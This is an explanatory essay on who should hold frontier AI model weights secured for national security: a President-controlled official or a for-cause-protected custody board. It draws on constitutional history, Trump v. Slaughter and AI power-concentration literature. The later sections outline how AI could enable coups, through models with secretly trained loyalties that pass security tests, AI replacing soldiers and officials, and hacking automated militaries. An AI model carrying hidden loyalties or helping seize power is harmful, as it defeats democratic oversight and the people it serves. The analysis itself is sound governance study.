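# Presidential control or insulated custody: who should hold frontier AI systems secured as national-security assets?

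## What is the dispute, and what does custody of a frontier AI system mean?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its day. In the United States, a handful of private companies build them. Officials increasingly regard the strongest models as national-security assets that a hostile state would like to steal and that the government therefore wants under guard. Whoever has custody of a model must guard it and will receive requests to use it, some from the President. The dispute is over whether the custodian should be an official whom the President can dismiss at any moment or a body that no President can simply command.

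### The President and the executive branch

The constitutional half of the dispute is much older than AI. Article II of the Constitution opens with the Vesting Clause, which places "the executive Power" in "a President of the United States of America". The Take Care Clause requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Under unitary executive theory, these clauses together mean that the President holds all federal executive power and must answer for how officials carry out the laws, so those officials are the President's deputies and the President must be able to direct or dismiss them.

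Apart from impeachment, the Constitution doesn't say how officials can be dismissed, so supporters of presidential control infer from its structure that the President can dismiss them. James Madison made this inference in the First Congress in 1789. He wanted a "chain of dependence" in which the lowest officers depend on the higher ones, the highest on the President, and the President on the public. The Supreme Court relied on his argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) when it struck down the job protection of members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud.

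The unitary executive theory has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the President supervises officials and may demand reports, set priorities and remove those who neglect their work, but if Congress has given a decision to a particular official, that official makes it. In the strong form, the President may make the decision instead, or dismiss any executive official who makes it in a way the President thinks is wrong. *The DIY Unitary Executive* describes strong unitarians as holding that the Vesting Clause lets the President control the discretion Congress has granted to agencies. It argues that a President who takes over an agency's decision should have to follow the procedures Congress set for the agency. On that view, if a statute required the agency to give written reasons before releasing a model, a President who took over the decision would have to give them too.

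Sunstein and Lessig (1994), in *The President and the Administration*, took a position in between. They argued that the Constitution does not itself give the President these decisions, but that, given how modern government works, one should presume Congress meant the President to have them. Congress could override that presumption with a statute that clearly keeps the President out of a decision. Outright opponents of the theory, whom *The Unitary Executive* (2024) calls anti-unitarians, go further and hold that Congress can shield administrators from both presidential dismissal and presidential direction under its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" for running the government.

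For well over a century, Congress legislated as if the anti-unitarians were right. Beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, it created independent agencies, usually run by boards whose members the President may remove only for a cause stated in the statute. The usual wording is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". This is called removal protection, or for-cause protection. At-will removal needs no reason, so a President may dismiss an at-will official for disagreeing about policy, while a protected official who disagrees can stay until the term ends. Dozens of agencies have such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Most are now legally doubtful, although the Court upheld the one covering the governors of the Federal Reserve on the day it decided *Slaughter*.

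Lawyers also sort federal officers by whom they answer to. Principal officers, such as department heads, answer directly to the President, and the Senate must confirm them. Inferior officers work under another officer below the President, and Congress may let a department head or a court appoint them without the Senate. "Inferior" means that the officer has such a supervisor and has little to do with importance, so an engineer who holds the only working key to a dangerous system could well be an inferior officer.

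Legal limits on presidential control often matter less in practice than the lawyers' dispute suggests. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, calls dismissal the main battleground of unitary executive theory but argues that the real limit on Presidents has been practical, since nobody can follow what nearly three million employees are doing. Career staff can delay an order, misread it, or never learn what the President wanted. A large department's size and confusion therefore protect it to some extent from presidential control. The custodian of a single AI model would have a small staff and make few decisions, so one White House aide could keep track of them all, and the custodian would have to rely on the law for protection.

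### Why guarding a model brings the government in

Guarding a frontier AI system mostly means guarding a file of model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The owner still has the original after a theft, so may not notice for some time. Stolen copies can't be recalled, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, in a comparison with nuclear technology, that weights can travel around the world within hours.

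Companies can protect such a file against ordinary criminals, but foreign intelligence services are harder to stop. The research organisation RAND has published a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies may need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to reach SL5, where the attacker is another state. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interprets RAND's findings to mean that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from taking the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, also concludes that the laboratories face threats from states that no single company can handle.

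These three sources are less independent than they look. The first two rely on the same RAND work, and RAND researchers helped write the third with staff of a security firm that discloses a commercial interest in the recommendations. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that laboratory insiders said foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The insiders are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the claim. But the basic point does not depend on it, because a company cannot arrest spies, has no intelligence service of its own, and cannot threaten a foreign government with retaliation.

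So the government comes in as a helper. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, vetting of personnel, joint security research and better protection for data centres. Each kind of help also gives the helper a hold on the company:

- An agency that vets staff can keep a particular researcher away from the model.
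- An agency that supplies secret warnings can press for changes whose justification the company has no means of checking.
- An agency that guards the building controls the door.

The strongest form of control is technical. Gekker and colleagues' ten most important priorities include "confidential computing", which keeps the weights sealed inside protected hardware even while the model is running, and a tamper-resistant module built to hold the weights. With that equipment, a thief who copies the file also needs the keys to use it, and so does the owner. If a government agency holds the keys, the company that paid for the model can run it only while the agency agrees.

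A company that depends on the government to keep its weights safe has to think hard before refusing the government's requests, even if nobody threatens it. The same presidential memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The two provisions are formally separate. The security partnerships are voluntary, and the bar on company vetoes covers systems the government has adopted. But a company that accepts the protection and also sells to the military has little room to refuse.

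This kind of leverage is not ownership, and it need not grow into full control. Defence contractors have long taken security support from the government while remaining private firms. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that states have taken authority over the strategic uses of every technology that changed the balance of power, whoever invented it, without owning the underlying science. "Every" may overstate the case, but the pattern is familiar.

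Harris and Harris consider what happens if the guarding works and the engineers also keep the system obedient. A few people then control it, and secrecy requires that they stay few. Harris and Harris imagine an official on a four-year political appointment ending up with more power than any leader in history. That prediction assumes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all tasks. But even with weaker systems, removing a person from the list of key-holders for good security reasons leaves one fewer person who could refuse an improper order.

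### Four powers that people call "control"

Arguments about who should "control" a model quickly become confused because the word covers at least four different powers. Suppose a military cyber unit wants to use a frontier model to break into a foreign port's computers.

Possession means having the weights on one's own machines and being able to copy them, delete them or shut the model down. The power to grant access is the power to issue or refuse the unit's credentials. Use authority is the power to decide that the port is a target and that the operation goes ahead. The power to regulate the developer is the power to make rules for the company that built the model, for instance on safety testing, and to penalise it for breaking them. A regulator can do this without access to the model, and has no say in whether the port is targeted.

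Custody normally means possessing something and controlling access to it, as a bank does with a safe-deposit box. But a government can control access to an AI model that a company still possesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to one of its models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can also get access to models without regulating them. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access and disclaims any mandatory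 licensing.

The separation matters because a person can accept a claim to one power and reject a claim to another. Someone may think that only the President should decide whether to attack the port, but that the President should not keep the keys. A custodian without use authority cannot lawfully start an operation, but it can veto one by withholding the keys, because the cyber unit needs the model and cannot run it without them. That veto disappears if the same person or body holds both custody and use authority.

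The law alone cannot keep the powers apart, though. Anyone who has the weights and a large enough data centre can run the model without permission, so a custodian could itself misuse it.

### The custody board

Suppose Congress creates a custody board to hold the weights and access keys of one privately built frontier model. The company still owns the model and earns money from it, but runs it with access the board grants. The board decides by majority vote who else gets access. It cannot choose military targets and does not regulate the AI industry.

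The custody board's design copies the FTC's. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the FTC as five commissioners whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, serving staggered seven-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board has the same number of seats, terms and party limit, and the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Its members are principal officers, and the chief engineer they hire to run the vault is an inferior officer.

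Staggered terms delay a President's influence over the board but don't prevent it. With five seats, seven-year terms and evenly spaced vacancies, one seat opens about every 17 months, so a President would fill two or three of the five in a single four-year term. The board would eventually lean towards the President's party, but the President could not change its majority immediately.

Proposals for AI boards with real power already exist. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts binding authority over a government-run AI project, including a say in the training of new models. The custody board's job is narrower because a private firm has already built its model.

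Suppose the President orders the board to open the model to a White House team that wants to use it to search the private messages of political opponents, and the board refuses. Removal protection is valuable in this case because, if board members serve at will, the President can dismiss them and look for replacements who will agree. Members who foresee this may give way before anyone is dismissed.

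In a different case, a foreign state is attacking the power grid and the President wants to use the model to defend it, but three members refuse because they think the risk of losing control of the model is too great. They may be wrong. They may also have grown too close to the company, or dislike the President. The same protection covers them, because a mistaken judgment is not obviously neglect of duty, and a court could take months to decide whether it is. Voters did not choose the members and cannot remove them.

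A custodian whom the President can dismiss may be unable to resist misuse, but one protected from dismissal may answer to nobody. A dismissible official can still resign in public protest, or refuse and accept the consequences. A protected board still depends on Congress for its budget and its statute, although the majority in *Slaughter* was not much reassured by this and warned that agencies independent of the President often end up subservient to Congress. Harris and Harris want a chain of command in which no single person or group can use the technology unchecked and the project's leaders answer to elected representatives, but they leave open how to achieve both.

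## Why should an elected President control dangerous capabilities?

Someone has to control a secured AI model, and supporters of presidential control argue that it should be an official voters can replace, or someone that official can dismiss. They add that one person acts faster than a committee, that a power taken from the President goes to somebody less visible, and that unelected custodians of a decisive capability might keep it for themselves. Most of these arguments are over two centuries old and concern government in general. Some are stronger when applied to frontier AI systems, while others are much weaker.

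### One person to blame

While the states were deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, some critics wanted the President to share power with a council, as most state governors did. Alexander Hamilton replied in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that a council mainly helps officials avoid responsibility. He argued that officials become unworthy of trust far more often than they commit crimes, so the public restrains them mainly through blame and needs to know whom to blame. When several people share a decision, each can point at the others. His example was New York's council for appointments. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public never learned whose influence had led to them.

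The custody board could also leave voters with nobody to punish for a failure. Suppose it votes 3–2 to give a contractor access, and a foreign spy service steals the weights from the contractor. The majority can say they relied on the chief engineer's secret assessment, the other two members can say they voted against access, and the President can say the law gave no power to replace any of them for bad judgment. All of these excuses may be true. If the custodian serves at will, the President cannot claim to have lacked that power, because the President was free to appoint someone better.

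Hamilton, writing as Publius in *The Federalist 72*, described the people who manage executive business as the President's "assistants or deputies", subject to the President's supervision. Madison's "chain of dependence" rests on the same idea. In the House debate of 1789, excerpted in Teaching American History's *A Debate on the President's Removal Power*, he argued that the power to remove officers makes the President answerable for them, and exposes the President to impeachment for letting their serious crimes go unpunished or for failing to supervise them. If the Senate had to approve each removal, the President would no longer be answerable for the officers, and the Senate would not really become answerable in the President's place. George Clymer of Pennsylvania asked why citizens should be called together every four years to choose "a mere cipher".

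In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld an independent prosecutor whom the President could not freely dismiss. Justice Antonin Scalia, the lone dissenter, wrote that there is only one President, so the people know whom to blame. The Court's majority in *Slaughter* added that they also know whom to fire. Presidents tend to get the blame whoever was in charge. The Heritage Foundation's *The Contested Removal Power* argues from this that Congress disappoints the public's expectations when it puts obstacles between the President and the people carrying out the law.

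Hamilton changed his stated position on removal. In Federalist 77, he wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers as well as to appoint them, and Madison's opponents quoted this in the House. Hamilton then sent word that "upon more mature reflection" he agreed with Madison, as The Constitutionalist's *Upon More Mature Reflection* (2026) recounts. Opponents suspected that he wanted to be Treasury Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *The President's Removal Power* finds "significant ambiguity" both in what the Framers thought about removal and in what the First Congress decided. This is a problem for lawyers who rely on the founders' authority, but the argument about blame doesn't depend on what Hamilton believed in 1788.

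### How much an election can do

An election is an imprecise way to assign blame for a single decision. A voter casts one vote every four years on everything a President does, and the decision to let one agency use one AI model is unlikely to determine that vote. Elena Kagan, a former Clinton White House official who now sits on the Supreme Court, defended strong presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001) but conceded much of this. She wrote that winning an election rarely proves that the public supports even the winner's most important positions, and that the winner may not have received the most votes.

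She replies that Presidents need public support to get anything done once in office, so they have a continuing reason to consider what the country as a whole wants. She adds that without the President, the people left to influence an agency would be its own officials, career staff, interest groups and congressional committees, all with weaker ties to the national public. Board members on seven-year terms would have weaker ties too.

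Kagan thought the incentive survives into a second term, because Presidents still want achievements, a chosen successor and a good name in history. But in *The Federalist 72* Hamilton opposed barring Presidents from running again, partly because an ambitious leader facing certain departure would be "much more violently tempted" to hold on to power by other means. The Twenty-second Amendment imposed a term limit in 1951. The Constitution still has the single executive Hamilton wanted, but it no longer gives a re-elected President the incentive he relied on to keep that executive honest.

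Kagan's answer is probably good enough for a clean-air rule, since a bad rule does limited damage before the next President can repeal it. It is much less reassuring for a capability that could help its holder stay in office, because it relies on the President caring about a successor and a legacy, and so expecting to leave.

Kagan also tied accountability to openness. She contrasted Ronald Reagan, whose staff usually influenced regulations privately, with Bill Clinton, who issued public directives to agencies and claimed the results as his own. She wrote that a President who supervises in secret is freer to favour narrow interests. Nearly everything about a guarded model would be secret, perhaps including the list of people who may use it, and voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. Kagan believed that few exercises of presidential power stay hidden for long. But she was discussing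 regulation, where affected firms have to know the rules, whereas nobody has to tell the target of a secret search that the government used a model to conduct it.

Defenders of presidential control can fairly answer that the board's decisions would be just as secret, and that if a President's decision does become public, it should be traceable to one person. But accountability would still depend on a leak, or on an inspector or a member of Congress with access to the facts.

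Madison relied on impeachment as the final safeguard against presidential abuse. But a President could misuse a model in an afternoon, while impeachment requires Congress to learn what happened, a majority of the House to accuse, and two-thirds of the senators present to convict. Removing a protected board member can also be slow if the member contests the dismissal in court, so the slowness of impeachment alone is not a reason to prefer a board.

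Some scholars have lost confidence in presidential control since Kagan wrote. Mashaw and Berke examined immigration, climate policy and the organisation of government under Barack Obama and in Donald Trump's early years in office, and they criticise the assumption that strong presidential direction is both effective and democratically legitimate. Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum (2023) argue that Kagan misjudged how far a principled legal line could reconcile broad presidential authority with the rule of law. Both criticisms concern government as a whole, but they apply with more force to a secret programme, which lacks the publicity that Kagan counted on.

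### Speed and secrecy

Hamilton's other argument for a single executive was "energy". One person, he wrote, generally acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group, and each added person reduces these qualities. He thought this was partly because people often oppose a plan they had no hand in, and if they were consulted and disapproved, pride makes them want it to fail. He considered the resulting delay often useful in a legislature, where it gives members time to think, but of no benefit in the executive and very dangerous in war.

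During an attack on the power grid, the board members would have to assemble, read secret evidence, argue and vote before the President could use the model. If the attacker is also using AI, the situation may change before they finish reading. This need for speed makes the argument for presidential control stronger for a frontier AI system than for most of government. A decision about misleading advertising, for example, can usually wait a month.

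Hamilton's remarks on war, though, concern use authority, or who directs the war, not who guards the weapons. If the President alone decides whether to use the model, and the board only keeps the weights safe and checks that an order is genuine, little speed is lost. The board causes delay when it debates whether the order is wise. So one can accept everything Hamilton says about energy and still want a separate custodian, provided the custodian cannot delay a valid order for long.

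Dismissing a custodian doesn't give the President immediate access to the system, because a replacement has to arrive, obtain the keys and learn how the system works. Kagan quotes a 1994 article in which the unitary executive theorists Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash say that the President must also be able to nullify a subordinate's decision or exercise the subordinate's discretion personally. These powers may add little to the threat of dismissal at an ordinary agency, but in an emergency they determine whether the President can use the model without waiting for a replacement.

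Speed is worth less, however, when nobody can undo a mistake. Kagan counts energy in the President's favour only if the government's ability to act and react matters more than avoiding every error. That is usually true of regulation, but once a stranger has a copy of the weights, no later decision can get it back. A long blackout also does irreversible damage, so delay isn't automatically the cautious choice. There is a good case for going slowly before copying the weights or sending them anywhere, and for acting quickly when the model can do its work without leaving the vault.

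Kagan generally supported presidential direction but was hesitant about it for the most scientific or technical decisions, where political judgment has least to contribute. That exception would cover deciding whether a data centre is secure enough to receive the weights, but not whether to attack a foreign port.

Hamilton's single decision-maker is also somewhat idealised. Kagan admits that when she writes "the President" she often means the President and close policy advisers, whom nobody elected. She answers that every rival for power has a staff too, and that the White House is small enough for a President to control. Even so, an aide could manage the access list while the President rarely looks at it.

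### Where the power goes

If Congress protects the board from the President, others will try to influence it. Kagan observed in a footnote that insulating officials from the President tends in practice to strengthen Congress's authority over them. She attributes this largely to the veto. When a President has publicly backed an agency's decision, Congress usually needs two-thirds of each house to overturn it, so its threats are weak. An agency in which the President has no stake lacks this protection and yields to Congress sooner. As evidence, she cites a 1982 article on antitrust by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, which indicated that Congress dictates more successfully to independent commissioners than to cabinet secretaries.

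Committees and subcommittees hold most of this influence, and their members don't represent the country as a whole. The legislator who controls the custody board's budget might have more say over the model than the President does, and only the voters of one state or district could vote that legislator out.

The *Slaughter* majority quoted Kagan's footnote against independent agencies, but Kagan joined the dissent. Her vote may be consistent with her article, which favoured presidential control as policy but accepted that Congress could limit it. She thought the unitary executive theorists had failed to prove that the Constitution requires presidential control.

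Defenders of independent agencies don't object to congressional influence, since Congress is elected too. Just Security's *A SCOTUS Bench Memo for Trump v. Slaughter, the FTC Removal Case* summarises a brief in which a group of former senior Republican officials told the Court that such agencies answer both to the President, who can remove members for cause, and to Congress, which can redesign them. On this view, the board has two overseers, and neither can simply take it over. The drawback, which Hamilton described, is that two overseers can blame each other.

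Bamzai and Prakash (2023) raise a different objection in *The Executive Power of Removal*. If Congress may limit the grounds on which a President removes an officer, they ask, what stops it from limiting the grounds for a pardon or a court's judgment? Madison warned in 1789 that a legislature with such discretion could move powers between branches as it liked. The comparison with pardons is imperfect because the Constitution expressly gives the President the pardon power but does not expressly grant a power to dismiss officers. Still, the worry about an open-ended congressional power is reasonable, and anyone defending the custody board needs to explain why the same reasoning would not let Congress insulate the Defense Department.

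Congress may also get less of the displaced power than Kagan's account suggests. As she notes, Congress relies heavily on "fire alarm" oversight, in which it waits for somebody to complain. The Federal Trade Commission annoys many firms that then complain. But if a custodian worked in secret, few of the people it annoyed could identify it as the cause, apart from the company that owns the model. That would leave the company and the board's own staff in a strong position.

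An agency is "captured" when it comes to serve the firms it is supposed to watch. The custody board is highly vulnerable to capture because it deals mainly with one company, whose engineers understand the model better than anyone else, and board members may hope to work there later. Kagan cites Calabresi and other scholars for the view that a President, who has a national constituency, can better resist such narrow interests.

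There is evidence that the President's power to dismiss an agency's head does not reliably prevent industry capture. Forty consumer and privacy groups told the Court in *Slaughter* that industries had too often dominated agencies without independence, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Agriculture. The groups were arguing for one side, but being right about even one of these agencies would be enough to show this. A company that can't win over three board members may find it easier to win over one President, particularly if it can spend money on the next campaign.

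The board's staff could quietly come to control the board. Kagan describes the general problem that subordinates know more than their superiors and have interests of their own. If the chief engineer says that a transfer is unsafe, the board's members have little means of checking. A President has even less, with a whole government to run, so five people who do nothing else are better placed to catch the chief engineer in a half-truth.

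However, their narrow job can distort their judgment. In *Morrison*, Scalia warned that a prosecutor with a single target and no other duties would lose all sense of proportion. A custodian responsible for a single asset might likewise treat a small risk of theft as worse than a large risk to a city. The President has to weigh both risks and will be blamed if either one materializes.

### Custodians who could take over

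The concerns so far are that custodians might be slow, timid or too friendly with the company. Supporters of presidential control also raise the more alarming possibility that, if the model gives a decisive advantage to whoever runs it, the people holding the weights may not need anyone's permission to use it.

Hamilton rejected the idea that power is always safer with several people than with one. He argued that a group is more dangerous than an individual unless it is large enough to make conspiracy difficult, because its members combine their influence and a capable leader can unite them. A single ruler is easier to watch and is suspected sooner. He pointed to the decemvirs, ten Roman magistrates who seized power together and were more frightening as a group than any one of them would have been alone. He thought even a council of twelve was small enough for an "easy combination". On the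 custody board, three members would be enough for such a combination.

For most agencies this danger is slight. Federal Trade Commissioners can issue subpoenas, but they have no practical means of overthrowing the government. The argument for presidential control is therefore much stronger for a capability that could entrench its holder, and its strength depends on how capable the model is. A system that is very good at finding software flaws might let a few people do terrible damage, but it would not by itself let them govern. They would also need computing power, electricity and the cooperation, or at least the inaction, of the armed forces.

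Removal protection adds less to the danger than one might expect. Plotting to seize power is malfeasance on any reading, so the President could lawfully dismiss members who did it. The protection would delay dismissal and require some proof, which could do serious harm in a crisis. But custodians prepared to use the model against the government would be unlikely to hand over the keys when dismissed. The President would then need soldiers or engineers who could cut off the machines, even if the custodians had served at will.

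A President could also attempt a takeover. In the 1789 debate, James Jackson of Georgia called himself a friend of energetic government but still thought the removal power too great for one man who already had so much constitutional power. William Smith of South Carolina warned colleagues who were impressed by George Washington's virtues that later Presidents might not deserve the same confidence. Three board members who wanted to seize power would have to defeat a President who commands the armed forces, while a President with the same aim would already command them and could get to the model much more easily if its custodians could be fired at will.

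Hamilton argued that the public can watch one person more closely than a group, and that voters can then act on what they see. This is persuasive if the model cannot keep a President in office, because the next election will still take place and the winner will take control of the model. But if the model can help the President prevent or rig that election, supporters of presidential control can no longer rely on it as the safeguard and must show that something else would stop the President in time.

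## Why keep dangerous capabilities out of a President's direct control?

The next election is one check on a bad President. Another is that Presidents have needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse, delay or talk to a reporter. A capable AI system can do much of those people's work, so a President with direct control of one would need far fewer willing helpers.

Some people conclude from this only that no President should be able to use a dangerous model alone. Others draw a stronger conclusion, which needs more support, that the President should not have custody of the model either, even through an official the President can fire at will.

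### The people a President needs

Rozenshtein's 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* illustrates the practical limits on a President's control by quoting Harry Truman on Dwight Eisenhower, the general about to succeed him. Truman said Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders, "And nothing will happen."

Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this obstacle, and describes five ways it would concentrate power in the White House. One is permanent emergency. Courts usually defer to Presidents in a crisis, which was tolerable when crises ended. If foreign states can use AI to attack power grids and banks continually, the crisis might not end, and surveillance that a President sets up during a two-day attack may stay in place afterwards. The United States already has more than 40 continuing national emergencies.

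Another is what he calls perfect enforcement. No government has had the staff to punish every offence, so officials have had to choose which to pursue, and Congress wrote harsh penalties expecting them to do so. A system that found every visa overstay and issued the removal orders would end the staff shortage and much of the leniency that results from it. AI could also give a President great influence over what people hear. The First Amendment doesn't limit how much the government may say, so during a scandal the White House could send each voter a different reassuring story. AI could also make secret national-security decisions too fast and too obscure for anyone to review.

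The lecture takes its title from a mechanism for controlling the executive branch itself. Engineers would train a model on the President's speeches, orders and social media posts, and officials would have to clear their decisions with it. The President would occasionally review a sample of its answers and correct them. Rozenshtein calls the result "TrumpGPT". A President can normally attend to 20 or 30 issues, but the model could supply a presidential opinion on a wetlands permit or an organic food label. It could also scan staff emails for signs of dissent.

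Rozenshtein replies to supporters of the unitary executive that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug", because slack and expert dissent may be what prevents tyranny. He cites Project Maven, a Defense Department program that analyses video, as a gain in efficiency because 20 people using AI now do work that once took 2,000. That change also cuts the number of people who see the work and could object to it by a factor of 100.

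A February 2026 Lawfare article notes that the armed forces teach their members military values, so a model that replaces human decision-makers has to understand those values too. Someone must decide what those values are and train the model in them. A model might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than a frightened lieutenant, but only if its trainers want it to.

### Is friction worth keeping?

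Friction has a mixed record of protecting liberty. An official can delay a lawful order because they dislike the policy as easily as they can delay an unlawful order on principle. Friction also failed to prevent the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, which thousands of officials and soldiers carried out.

Resistance by officials also gives a President a grievance to use, and the complaint that they are unresponsive may be true. President Trump often blamed the "deep state" for delaying or resisting his policies in his first term, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) on how elected leaders erode democracy. In the commentary's account, such leaders present an attack on the old establishment as an improvement to democracy. The public then divides over whether the leader is threatening democracy or deepening it.

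Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, put several of the defenders' objections to Rozenshtein in a recorded conversation in December 2025, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Rozenshtein said that approving of such control because one likes the current President is a special case of liking dictatorship. Goldsmith replied, "Why dictatorship? The president's elected". He said that if the AI stays within the law, it gives the country a stronger unitary executive, and that Presidents as far back as Jefferson have tried to impose their will on the bureaucracy.

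Rozenshtein answered that nobody is sure how to build a model that reliably follows the law, or whether Congress would require one. He suggested imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. Beyond that, he conceded, the disagreement is about democratic theory. People who think the President best represents the nation will welcome the change, while those who think the public's will emerges from the President, Congress and career officials together will not.

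Goldsmith's condition that the AI stays within the law matters more than he acknowledged. Officials who resist illegal orders are one of the main ways the law restrains a President today. Goldsmith can't just assume that the law will still restrain the President without those officials.

Goldsmith also doubted that a model trained on the President's preferences would work. He cited a US attack on a boat in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that President Trump later said he would not have wanted. Goldsmith asked how such a model would have done better than the people involved, and Rozenshtein agreed that this President's preferences are unstable. Goldsmith added that agencies learn new facts by arguing with each other, and that a sensible President might prefer a model trained on an expert defence secretary's judgment. He also thought the government probably lacked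 the competence to build such a system within three to five years.

In reply, Rozenshtein settled for the narrower claim that the AI need only reflect the President's wishes better than the existing chain of human subordinates does, and that even a 10 per cent more powerful executive would matter a great deal. This claim is much harder to dispute. Models have also improved a lot since the conversation, which has weakened doubts about whether AI can do office work more than doubts about unstable preferences and government competence.

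But none of this requires a frontier system, as Rozenshtein stresses. He says that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email in 2025, though he later admitted he did not know how far the effort got. Anyone can download Llama 2's weights, so Meta could not have refused to supply the model. Even a custody board that guarded the country's best model perfectly could not stop the White House from running a weaker one on its own computers.

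The loss of friction therefore matters to the choice of custodian only for jobs that weaker models can't do. Suppose searching the private messages of the President's opponents is one of those jobs. It would once have taken a large team of analysts, but now takes one aide and the guarded model. The custodian may then be the only person outside the President's circle who has to agree. Whether the President can fire the custodian for refusing matters far more than it did when hundreds of other people could also refuse.

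### Opaque models inside official secrecy

People can refuse an improper order only if they understand what it involves. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will make this much harder in national security. The inner box of her title is the model, because even its designers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer. The outer box is official secrecy, which hides the whole operation from almost everyone.

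Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, credits Deeks with showing how this obstructs oversight. Government lawyers who must judge whether an operation is legal will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn why an AI-powered weapon failed, how autonomously it operated, or whether an intelligence report came from an AI tool, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also have little interest in finding out, since both parties regard AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

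Courts are no quicker. In *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, Handrinos (2026) reports a lecture in which Deeks pointed out that judges must wait for someone to bring a case and then defer heavily to the executive.

This kind of argument, which supporters of insulation often cite, helps the case for a custody board less than they might hope. The board would work inside the same secrecy, and its five members couldn't explain the model's answers either. The President doesn't always gain, either. In Rozenshtein's example of the double black box, a foreign AI probes the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m. The US military's AI detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and, in less than another second, chooses a counterattack under standing instructions. Three minutes after the probe, it has disabled foreign air defences. An officer hears about this at 3:51, and the President hears at breakfast.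 Denying the President direct control of the AI would have changed nothing, because the President took no part in the response.

Deeks's remedy would involve the President more. She suggests that Congress require the President to sign off on high-risk uses of national-security AI, much as existing law does for covert action. The signature would leave a record of who decided. Patel doubts that such procedures fit the technology well, because they assume separate actions that someone can report, while a system that helps battlefield commanders may run continuously.

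Even without understanding the model, a separate custodian could keep a useful record of who asked for access, for what stated purpose, and how much computing power they used. A custodian who serves at will could keep the same record, but the President could order it to leave something out.

### Taking power with AI

Until now, a President who wanted to stay in office illegally would have needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators depend on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. AI that did those jobs and obeyed the ruler would end that dependence. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

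The most direct way to seize power with AI is to replace soldiers and officials with systems that are loyal to one leader. A head of state could do this openly, one department at a time, and argue that each step saves money. Someone who controls a model's training could also secretly make it serve one person while still passing every security test, so that the armed forces install it in their robots and learn of its loyalty only during the coup. Or a few officials could reserve for their own use a system far better than any human at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy, and use it to gain strength until they were ready to act. Hacking would be especially dangerous against an automated army because the attacker can end up in control of the machines, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes.

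Presidents are unusually well placed to do some of this. They command the armed forces, so they can order the military to replace soldiers with AI. They can also restrict a model to a few trusted aides for security reasons that outsiders can't easily challenge. The danger of secret loyalties comes mainly from whoever trains the model, although a President could pressure the trainers.

The argument depends on AI being more broadly capable than humans, and there is no past case to test it on. Its claim about ordinary coups is better supported, since plotters have always needed many people to cooperate or at least stand aside.

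Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their systems to help anyone seize power, to audit them for hidden loyalties, and to share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for official use, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Developers and governments could do much of this no matter who held the weights. Custody would also not protect against a hidden loyalty that someone trained into the model before the custodian received it.

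Sharing access, by contrast, depends on the custodian. If staff who answer to Congress and the courts could use the same model as the White House, the President would have no private advantage. Credentials would let them use it without creating extra copies of the weights for spies to steal. But if the custodian served at the President's pleasure, the President could have everyone else's credentials cancelled in an afternoon.

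### Elections as a remedy

Political scientists have studied how elected leaders make it hard for voters to remove them. When an elected executive gradually dismantles democratic institutions, they call it executive aggrandizement.

A slide into dictatorship can begin with a plausible emergency. Katz (2022) describes the typical pattern in David Driesen's *The Specter of Dictatorship*, in which an elected leader starts to talk of a rising threat and, to meet it, centralises control over many agencies, including independent bodies such as courts and public prosecutors. A President who took personal charge of a frontier model during a cyber-attack would fit this description even if the attack was real and the President's motives were honest, which makes the early stages hard to judge.

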